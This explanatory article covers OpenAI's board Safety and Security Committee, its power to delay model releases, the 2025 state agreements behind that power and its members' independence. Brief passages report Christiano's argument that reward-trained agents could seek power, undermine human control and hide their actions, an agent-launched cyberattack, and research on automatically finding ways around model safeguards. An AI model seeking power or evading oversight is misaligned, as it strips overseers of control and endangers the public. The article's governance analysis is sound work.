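# Board safety committees with power to delay frontier AI model releases

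## What is a board safety committee, and why did OpenAI create one?

A board safety committee is a small group of a company's directors who oversee how it handles dangers to the public, its customers or its workers. A few artificial intelligence (AI) developers have given such committees an unusual power to hold back new products. The clearest case is the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It can require OpenAI to delay or halt the release of a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model that is at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Release means making a model available to users outside the company, which may already have used it internally for months. The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body, and less than four months later OpenAI made it an oversight body.

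A corporation's board of directors chooses the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. Managers do nearly everything else. Most directors of a large company have other jobs and learn about its daily work mainly from its managers. Since a full board cannot study every subject closely, it forms committees of a few directors to handle particular matters, such as the accounts or executive pay, and report back. The board decides whether a committee can act in its name or only advise it before a full board vote. OpenAI's committee has had each kind of role at different times.

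### Testers, managers and directors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules for testing models for severe risks and choosing safeguards, involves three levels of people in decisions about potentially dangerous models. A harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas of risk, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. It defines two thresholds in each area. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of danger, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI first assigned the Critical rating in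 September 2026, to its model Astra. In *Path to Astra*, the company judged that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Before OpenAI deploys a model covered by the rules, staff run automated tests as proxies for dangerous skills and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If doubt remains, they can, for example, ask outside experts to try to elicit those skills from the model or commission laboratory studies. The Safeguards Report describes how the model could still cause severe harm and which protections apply to each route. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the protections suffice. The group can then recommend deployment,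 ask for more testing of the safeguards, or call for stronger ones.

"OpenAI Leadership", not the group, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. OpenAI defines the term as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person may also act without the group's participation, since its members have, in OpenAI's word, no ability to "filibuster".

OpenAI's chief executive approves releases, and the board oversees the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the whole process, review decisions and require reports from management, and the full board can reverse management's decisions. These rules do not require the chief executive to get the committee's approval before each release.

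The Safety Advisory Group and the committee are easy to confuse because they have similar names and both look at safety evidence, but only the committee's members have formal power over OpenAI's chief executive, whom they can remove as directors. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. An adviser who thinks a release is too dangerous is therefore disagreeing with the leaders who decide whether to reappoint them. The group is also older than the committee. OpenAI created it in the first, beta version of the Preparedness Framework to help leadership and the board prepare for safety decisions. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the group makes recommendations to leadership and the committee oversees major model releases.

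The version of the Preparedness Framework that sets out these roles dates from April 2025. OpenAI has said that it will revise it, but other documents still rely on it for now. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new Californian and European law, refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for detail on who governs deployment. When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed something broader. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing a safety review at each stage from training to release. Its wording on the two bodies was looser, saying only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review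 the company's conclusions and that the committee may oversee them.

### An advisory committee with the chief executive on it

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led the committee, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security were also members. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to evaluate and further develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards over 90 days.

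OpenAI had recently begun to train its next frontier model, which it expected to bring a new level of capability. It had also just lost the two leaders of its research on controlling future AI systems, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was also a co-founder. When he left, Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Six months earlier, the board had dismissed Altman and then taken him back.

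Nobody outside the board can say with confidence which of these things led it to create the committee. OpenAI mentioned the new model in its announcement and said that it welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment", but it did not mention the departures. Morris connected the committee to the departures. The only evidence for that connection is that the two came within weeks of each other, and part of his account is wrong. He wrote that Altman had dismantled an "original" safety board to which Sutskever and Leike belonged. OpenAI had in fact broken up Superalignment, which was a research team of employees, not a committee of directors, and had no authority over management.

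The first committee combined all three levels. Its members included the head of preparedness, whose field is testing models for severe risks; Altman, the chief executive, who decides on releases; and the directors whose job is to check him. Altman could help draft recommendations about his own management and then receive them as a director. This was defensible for a three-month review of procedures, because an advisory body needs people who know how the work is done, but it made the committee almost useless as a check on management.

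Two more directors joined the committee when they joined the board: Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, in June, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, in August. When OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment, it still listed Altman as a member and still described the committee's job as making recommendations.

### The 90-day review

The outcome of the review came on 16 September 2024, in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The company announced that it was adopting the committee's recommendations, which it grouped under five headings:

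1. **Governance.** The committee itself would become an independent oversight committee of the board.
2. **Security.** OpenAI would divide up access to information more strictly inside the company and add staff to its round-the-clock security teams. It was also considering a centre through which AI companies could share intelligence about threats.
3. **Transparency.** OpenAI would look for further ways to explain its safety work. It already published system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks.
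4. **Outside collaboration.** OpenAI would seek more independent testing of its models and push for safety standards across the industry. It pointed to a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory on the safe use of AI by laboratory scientists, and to recent agreements with the American and British AI Safety Institutes.
5. **A single framework.** OpenAI would build its launch practices into one safety and security framework with defined criteria for a successful launch, and the committee would approve that framework.

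Only the first and last of these gave the committee anything. The first changed its standing, and the last gave it a say over the criteria OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is fit to launch, which may matter more in practice than the power to object to a single model at the last minute. The rest is mostly work already under way, along with intentions to "explore" or "look for more ways", and an outsider would struggle to check whether OpenAI had followed through on them. This account also comes from OpenAI itself. In May the company had promised to report publicly on the recommendations it adopted, but it made no such promise about any it rejected. It is unknown whether the full board turned down anything the committee asked for.

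### The change of September 2024

Under the new arrangement, Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were the other members. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer on the committee. Staff from the safety and security teams would meet with the committee regularly but not belong to it, and management would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

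OpenAI's post did not mention Altman or explain why he left the committee. Morris wrote that the company had "seemingly" removed him to address concerns about conflicts of interest. This is an inference, but a strong one, because a committee with authority to delay a launch must be able to refuse the person who wants to launch, and as a member Altman would have been judging his own decision.

The committee was "independent" only in the sense that it no longer included any managers. Its four members were still directors on OpenAI's own board, as was Altman. Morris's phrase that "an independent board" would run the committee suggests a separate body, but OpenAI did not create one.

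In the same post, OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, a new model. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on 12 September, four days before the post, which still described the independent committee in the future tense. The members who reviewed o1 before the release were therefore presumably the old ones, including Altman. If so, the review does not show how directors behave when the chief executive is not a member.

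### The Foundation and the company

In 2024 "the board" meant the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled a for-profit business. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to profit. The Foundation appoints the directors of the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had investigated OpenAI's plans for about a year and a half. He obtained concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

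The committee stayed with the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places it on the Foundation's board and commits to presenting material changes in the framework to the committee. For European purposes, OpenAI assigns risk oversight to a separate board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed in September 2026, has different roles on the two main boards. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he was joining the nonprofit's board and would serve on the committee, whose role he described as "overseeing risk management at OpenAI". He is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

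The Foundation and the business are also legally separate. When Bonta sued over a cyberattack that agents running on OpenAI's experimental models launched in July 2026, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* named both as defendants. The committee's members answer for safety as directors of a nonprofit, while a different corporation runs the business whose releases they may want to stop. A board's ordinary authority over its own managers does not by itself extend to another corporation, so since October 2025 the committee's power over releases has needed a firmer legal basis than the September 2024 announcement could give it.

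## What can OpenAI's committee stop, and on what legal basis?

Formally, the committee can stop OpenAI from releasing any model, including one that passes every test in the company's own rules. This power now rests on agreements from October 2025, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI has not published the documents that define the power in detail, and public descriptions of it differ slightly.

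The main public text is a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI's nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October 2025. Most of its numbered paragraphs are "Representations" in which OpenAI set out how the new structure would work. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on them when he agreed not to object. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also had a say because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. She issued a statement of no objection on 28 October on nearly the same conditions, according to the summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

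OpenAI Group PBC, whose releases the committee may want to stop, is not a party to the California memorandum, so its charter and its contract with the Foundation have to bind it instead. The charter limits what the company's directors may consider, and the contract gives the committee a say in releases.

### How the descriptions differ

OpenAI and the two states have described the committee's power several times since September 2024. Kolter, the committee's chair, described it himself in a November 2025 Associated Press interview, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

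| Date | Source | What the committee can do | Role of the full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI, announcement | Delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns | Shares the power ("along with the full board") |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Review decisions and require reports | Can reverse a decision or order a different course |
| October 2025 | California Attorney General, paragraph 9 | Use "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | No mention |
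| October 2025 | California Attorney General, paragraph 11 | Require mitigations, up to halting a release | No mention |
| October 2025 | Delaware Department of Justice | Require mitigations, up to halting a release | No mention |
| November 2025 | Kolter, speaking to O'Brien | "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" | No mention |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, account of its risk management | Oversee the company's safety decisions | No mention |

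Later descriptions of the power to delay releases leave out the full board. In 2024 OpenAI gave this power to the committee and the board together, and under the Preparedness Framework the board can reverse management's decisions. Paragraph 11 names only the committee. The omission matters because Altman sits on the full board but not on the committee.

It is unclear whether the committee gained any power in October 2025. OpenAI stated in paragraph 11 that the committee "has and will continue to have" its authority, and Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. If so, the nonprofit's board had probably granted the full power on 15 September 2024, and OpenAI's announcement the next day understated it.

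### Requesting, requiring and approving

A committee that can only request a delay needs management to agree. If it can require a delay, management must comply, but a release still goes ahead if the committee does nothing. With an approval right, management must wait until the committee consents. Suppose OpenAI plans a launch for Thursday and the committee cannot meet until Friday. The model would come out on Thursday if the committee only had the power to require a delay, but an approval right would block the launch until the committee consented, which gives management a strong reason to get the committee its evidence early.

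The documents best support a power to require action, including halting a release. Paragraph 11 and the Delaware summary both use the word "require" in this way. The approval right in paragraph 9 is less clear, although it sounds stronger. The memorandum does not explain what makes an approval right "effective". The right covers company actions "relating to safety and security as described above", but the earlier description concerns the committee's oversight of processes and practices and does not mention individual launches. The right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. As far as public documents show, the chief executive made the decisions at that time and the committee had a reviewing role, without a routine vote on each model.

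Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) gives a more generous reading. It was written by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups who had campaigned against the company's plans. OpenAI had first proposed, in December 2024, to leave the nonprofit with charitable work and no control over the business. Compared with that proposal, the group considered the approval right the most important change, but it conceded that the right's scope was either poorly defined or defined in documents that outsiders could not read. The two readings nearly agree if "effective" means that the company cannot proceed over the committee's objection. The committee would then have a veto it could choose to use, but management would not need its approval before every launch.

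Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, also read the deal as giving the committee real authority. He said in the CalMatters article *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that it envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee, with a right to control safety procedures and halt releases.

Kolter's "request" is the weakest of the three verbs and probably the least reliable guide to the committee's legal power. He was giving an example in an interview ("things like request delays"), and a chair who can require something will usually ask for it first. His wording could still matter in a dispute, because paragraph 9 refers back to earlier practice and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a committee that had only ever made requests had no right to do more. Paragraph 11 would counter that argument, because OpenAI separately confirmed there that the committee has the authority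 to require.

Under Paragraph 11, the committee can also halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, so management cannot prevent a halt just by showing that a model is within those thresholds. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework cover only severe harm in three fields. A chatbot that worsened its users' mental health would not cross any of these thresholds, but Kolter told O'Brien that such harm was among the committee's concerns.

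The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Under paragraph 11, the committee could still refuse a release that met all those conditions.

### Deciding by the mission alone

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. On safety and security, however, paragraph 8 of the memorandum requires the directors of OpenAI Group PBC to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had to put this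 limit on directors in the company's charter, where Delaware law allows a corporation to change the usual terms on which its board manages it.

If the committee ordered a two-month delay that would cost the company several billion dollars in sales, the ordinary rule would let directors weigh that loss against the danger, but paragraph 8 requires them to disregard it. Delaware imposed the same condition in almost the same words, judging by the passage of its formal statement that Not For Private Gain quoted. The only visible difference, which seems not to matter, is that Delaware's text refers to the company's "directors" and California's to its "Board".

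Paragraph 8 rules out money as an end in itself but leaves directors wide discretion otherwise. A director could argue in good faith that an early release serves humanity because the model will speed up medical research, or because its revenue will pay for safety work. The paragraph applies only to directors, while the Preparedness Framework leaves the decision to release with the chief executive or a delegate. It also covers only safety and security. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that it did not expressly extend to other areas where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

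The Foundation has a financial interest in the company. It received a stake of about 26 percent, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed. Directors who follow paragraph 8 will ignore that gain, but an outsider cannot tell whether they have. The group therefore wanted the attorneys general to require a written record, made at the time of each important decision, of how the committee reached it.

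### What OpenAI has not published

Three gaps in the public record make it impossible to settle how far the committee's power extends:

- The written consent of 15 September 2024. This is the resolution, signed by every director of the nonprofit, that set out the committee's authority. One phrase from it appears in paragraph 9. The full text might show whether the committee can halt a release without the rest of the board.
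- The contract between OpenAI Group PBC and the Foundation. OpenAI promised to give it to California's attorney general promptly, along with any material amendment, but made no promise to publish it. It should show whether management must obtain consent before a launch and what happens if management ignores a refusal.
- A definition of "safety and security". The memorandum has none. Paragraph 8 does count everything that committee members do in that role as a safety and security matter, so the committee could arguably bring a subject under the mission-only rule by acting on it. The contract may define the approval right more narrowly.

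The missing definition would matter most for decisions that mix safety with product policy, such as OpenAI's plan to let its chatbots produce erotica. CalMatters reported that Steven Adler, who had led a product safety team at OpenAI, argued that the public should not trust the company's assurances that it could do this safely. OpenAI could call such a change a matter of taste and customer choice, while committee members might call it a safety decision and expect to make the final decision. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to publish the written consent and any other document that described the committee's responsibilities.

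### The route of one release

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is still the best public guide to who decides what at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, but no replacement appears to have been published by mid-November. The delay is awkward because OpenAI expected, in the 2025 version, to update the rules before any of its models reached the Critical level, and Astra has now reached it. OpenAI's November account of risk management added one new practice, the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

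Suppose OpenAI wants to add a new model to ChatGPT. Automated tests suggest that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, which would put it at the High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and agrees, so staff list the ways a user could cause severe harm and match each with a safeguard, a way to test it and a pass mark. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up monitors to catch users who get around the refusals.

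The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether these protections are enough. It considers what rival companies' models can already do and tries to keep its recommendations, in OpenAI's words, "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If it recommends release and the chief executive agrees, the *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires OpenAI to record why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong.

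Public documents are much vaguer about the committee's role in a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major" releases, but it did not define "major". No public document specifies how long before launch the briefing must take place, or whether the committee reviews the model before or after the chief executive has decided. No public rule requires management to wait for the committee to reach a decision.

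Suppose committee members are briefed in time and learn that testers needed only an afternoon to defeat the refusals. They can require more information, which may hold up the launch without an order to delay it. Paragraph 11 also gives them the authority to order a delay, but OpenAI has not published how many members must agree, whether the chair can act alone in an emergency, or what form the order takes. It is also unclear whether management can appeal to the full board. A board can ordinarily take back powers it has given to a committee, and OpenAI did not rule this out in paragraph 11. It promised only to give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.

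The delay would last until the company had addressed the committee's concerns. The Preparedness Framework gives examples of evidence that could show this. OpenAI could hire experts to attack the improved model and measure how much effort they need. It could also test how many misuse attempts the monitors catch and time how quickly staff fix a newly discovered weakness. Or it could release the model first to a small group of vetted customers. The new results would presumably go back through the Safety Advisory Group and management before reaching the committee. No public document sets the standard of proof, names the person who lifts the delay or limits how long it can last.

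The memorandum also leaves open whether the committee can recall a model that is already in use. Halting a "release" most naturally means stopping one that has not yet happened. But the wider phrase "mitigation measures" could cover withdrawal, and OpenAI promised to give the committee reports on how models behave after release. Whether the committee's power covers models in training depends on the words "model development" in paragraph 9.

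The committee's influence over the rules themselves is just as uncertain. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve a single safety framework for model launches. Under the 2025 rules, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and management decides on them. OpenAI says material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to the committee "for oversight", which could mean only that the committee sees a presentation. If the committee does not have to approve the rewritten Preparedness Framework, management can weaken the safety requirements for every future release, and the committee can only object to models one at a time.

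### Who could enforce a refusal?

If OpenAI Group PBC released a model after the committee had told it to stop, the Foundation would be the obvious party to act. It could presumably sue under the contract, although the unpublished terms might restrict how. Its board could also replace the company's directors. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so most of the Foundation's directors would be deciding whether to act against themselves as directors of the company.

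The attorneys general do not share that conflict. They supervise nonprofits, and Not For Private Gain argued that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors neglected their duties, for instance if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. A state could then challenge the committee's failure to give an order, which goes further than enforcing the orders it gives. Neglect would be hard to prove without records of what the committee knew and why it acted as it did.

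The memorandum gives California a clearer route to court than most regulators would have, because OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes under it. Neither party can end it without the other's written consent. Bonta has already shown he is willing to sue OpenAI, in the case over the July 2026 cyberattack. The memorandum does not give employees, users or the wider public a right to enforce it.

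But his office might not find out in time. Changes to the committee's authority require "advance notice", with no minimum period, but the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its own special share rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review those transactions, but not changes to the committee's authority. OpenAI did not agree to tell the state when the committee orders a delay or management resists one. The directors who must be available to meet the office twice a year come from the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, not the Safety and Security Committee.

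Even a regulator who learned of a refusal at once would still have to act before the launch. A judge could order OpenAI to take a model off its own servers, but could do little about one whose weights (the numbers that make it work) the company had already published for download.

### Would the power survive a stock-market listing?

Nothing in the California memorandum ends the committee's power if OpenAI sells shares to the public. The Foundation controls the appointment of directors, and can block changes to the company's stated mission, only while it holds a special class of shares called Class N. Giving up those shares would be the Foundation board's own decision. Paragraphs 9 and 11, which cover the committee, do not make its power depend on the Foundation holding Class N shares.

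The contract behind the approval right may be less secure. OpenAI promised that nobody could end its separate contract to provide the Foundation with staff and technology without the Foundation's written consent. It made no similar promise about the approval contract in paragraph 9. That contract could therefore contain an expiry date or a clause triggered by a listing, and the public would not know. If the contract ended, the authority in paragraph 11 would remain, but it would be harder to use because the company would no longer be contractually bound to obey.

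A listing would also change who can put pressure on directors. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's charter, stockholders can remove directors of OpenAI Group PBC by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26 percent means that removing a director it supports would take about nine-tenths of the remaining shares. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent just after the restructuring, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, so on those figures the other investors could not have reached two-thirds without it. Selling new shares would shrink both holdings and make it easier for other investors to remove a director who backed the committee, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

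Money would probably be the larger pressure. SmartAsset relayed reports that OpenAI expected to spend nearly $280 billion more than it brought in between 2026 and 2030. A company with that plan depends on investors' confidence in its next product, and a delayed model could lower its share price within hours. The public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller, so they offer little guidance. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly". Halting a release would be such a test for OpenAI.

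On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced its first formal step towards a listing, the submission of a draft S-1, which is the registration document for a public sale of shares. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the filing was confidential and that the company had not decided on timing. Altman has since suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027, according to a Financial Times report that SmartAsset cited. Anthropic has published its own filing, a 335-page document described in KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*. OpenAI would also have to publish its filing before selling shares. American securities rules generally require a company to attach its charter and most important contracts, so the filing may give outsiders their first chance to read the agreement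 that gives the committee its approval right.

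## Who sits on the committee, and how independent are they?

The committee has five members, none of whom manages OpenAI. Three are also directors of the business, OpenAI Group PBC. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are directors of the OpenAI Foundation only.

OpenAI named four of the committee's five members in September 2024. It appears to have announced only one change since then, Christiano's arrival in September 2026. *Our structure*, OpenAI's public description of its boards, names only the chair, so the table below assumes that nobody has left without an announcement. The commercial ties come mainly from a count that Not For Private Gain (2026) made shortly before Christiano joined. The career details come from OpenAI, the Foundation and The Information.

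| Member | Expertise | Other posts, present and past | Commercial ties to OpenAI or its market | Director of the business? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Machine learning, especially the safety and robustness of models | Heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon; in August 2024 also chief expert at Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan | None in the count, but Gray Swan is an AI safety and security start-up | No (non-voting observer) |
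| Adam D'Angelo | Running a technology company | Chief executive of Quora | Quora's Poe service is a major OpenAI customer | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Intelligence and security | Retired general; former director of the National Security Agency | None in the count | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Law | Former general counsel of Sony | None in the count | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment and model testing | US government adviser; founder of the Alignment Research Center | Joined after the count; OpenAI employee from 2017 to 2021 | No (non-voting observer) |

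Kolter's research is close to the committee's work. When he joined the board, OpenAI credited him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, which roughly means a proof that small hostile changes to an input cannot fool the model. In 2023 his team showed that a computer could search for ways around a language model's safeguards. He can judge for himself how hard testers tried to break a model's safeguards when management tells him they held up.

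Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only AI researcher on the committee. The members' expertise now covers two of the three dangers OpenAI tracks: cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. None has a published background in biology or chemistry, the third area, so they must rely on OpenAI's staff or outside experts for questions about biological weapons.

### Christiano's appointment

Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body where he has worked on testing frontier models.

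The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September that Christiano would join its board as a director but would be only an observer on the board of the business. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both boards as a director. The difference matters because OpenAI had promised to have a second director who served only the Foundation, and Christiano could not have filled that role if he had a full seat on both boards.

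He has kept his job at a government agency that tests frontier models while helping to oversee a company that makes them. In that job, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, presumably including those of rival companies' models. The recusal does not restrict his work on the committee, where he can examine OpenAI's models like any other member.

The Foundation did not say whether Christiano still owns any OpenAI shares from his years as an employee. After the restructuring, current and former employees, together with investors other than Microsoft, held 47 percent of the business. A committee member with a large holding would have a financial reason to dislike delays, so knowing this would help outsiders judge Christiano's independence.

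In his personal statement, Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. He said these numbers expressed his beliefs, and did not claim to have a model that could produce precise estimates.

Christiano's worry begins with AI that can do all the research needed to improve AI. Each improvement would then also produce better researchers, so progress could accelerate sharply. He thinks full automation could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He believes algorithms could improve more in the six months after that than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

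Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. Christiano argued that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done, and that recent incidents had made the danger more than theoretical. If developers build superintelligent AI without solving this problem, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die".

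He seems willing in principle to delay a model, since he listed slowing development among the steps a company can take alone. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took these issues. A director who publishes such a warning on the day of his appointment is unlikely to side quietly with management. However, he is only one of the committee's five members. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, but nearly all of the committee's work is confidential.

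### The rules on who may serve

Three paragraphs of the California Attorney General's memorandum control who can sit where:

- Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from being a director of the business. The chair may still attend every meeting of the business's board and its committees. He must receive everything that its directors regularly receive, as well as anything further they are sent about the safety and security of AI.
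- Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more director who serves only on the Foundation's board.
- Paragraph 15 requires most of the business's directors to be independent. They cannot be employees or managers, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The business's own board decides whether a relationship is serious enough to count.

OpenAI also agreed in paragraph 21 that directors who serve on both boards would take annual training on their duties to each. The business's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training, so the company helps teach the directors who oversee it what their job requires.

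These rules restrict only the chair's seat out of the committee's five. Paragraph 15 applies to the business's board, not to the committee. The Foundation could fill the other four seats with directors of the business, and the memorandum would not prevent it from reappointing Altman, who left the committee in 2024. The unpublished written consent of September 2024 may forbid that. The memorandum also doesn't set a minimum size for the committee or require any member to know about AI.

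### Did OpenAI meet the October 2026 deadline?

OpenAI announced its new structure on 28 October 2025, so the year allowed by paragraph 14 ended in late October 2026. Christiano joined about seven weeks before that deadline. His appointment very probably met the requirement, although California's wording is somewhat ambiguous.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not serve on the business's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, where NFP means the nonprofit. Christiano counts if "current" means in office at the deadline, but not if it means in office when the parties signed. Under the second reading, one of the seven people who sat on both boards at signing should have given up their seat on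 the business's board.

OpenAI seems to have had the second arrangement in mind at first. *Our structure* said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving on the Foundation's board alone, which sounds like moving an existing director. Even so, the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, accepted that Christiano's appointment met the requirement. It graded OpenAI as meeting the minimum for nonprofit control but not the intent, and said the timing looked like a public relations move after the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI platform. Timing is weak evidence of a motive, and OpenAI needed to find someone by October anyway.

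The share of Foundation directors who sit on both boards is about the same under either reading. Moving one existing director would have left eight of ten on both boards, and appointing Christiano left nine of eleven. For the committee, the appointment went beyond the agreements, because neither state required the second Foundation-only director to join it.

### Shared directors and commercial ties

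Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted ten Foundation directors. Nine also sat on the business's board, and six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The group did not calculate these figures for the committee, but they can be worked out from its list of names. The table assumes that Christiano has no commercial tie.

| | Foundation board before Christiano | Foundation board with Christiano | Committee before Christiano | Committee with Christiano |
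|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also directors of the business | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Commercial ties | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

On both measures the committee is more independent than the board it belongs to, and the gap is much wider for commercial ties. D'Angelo is the only committee member among the six. The other five are:

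- Sam Altman, who has invested in companies that are partners of OpenAI or supply it, including the fusion energy company Helion.
- Bret Taylor, the chairman of both boards, who runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots using OpenAI's models.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm Global Infrastructure Partners is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run two financial companies, Nubank and BNY, that are OpenAI customers.

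The count treats all these ties alike, although they could affect a director's judgement in different ways. A delayed model would probably make little difference to a large bank's profits. It could matter more to Quora, whose Poe service gives users access to chatbots. Even in Quora's case, the direction of any bias is uncertain, because Poe also competes with ChatGPT for users. Not For Private Gain did not give the amounts these companies pay OpenAI, which would help to show how serious the ties are.

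The count excludes Kolter's work for Gray Swan. If he still advises the company and that work counts as a tie to OpenAI's market, the committee's count rises to two of five. A firm that specialises in AI safety may gain when developers test their models more thoroughly, so this interest would more likely make him cautious than hasty.

The overlap with the business's board is a stronger reason to doubt the committee's independence. If the committee decides by simple majority, the three members who are also directors of the business could outvote Kolter and Christiano, who would need only one of the three to join them to win a vote. Before September 2026, Kolter would have had to persuade two of his three colleagues.

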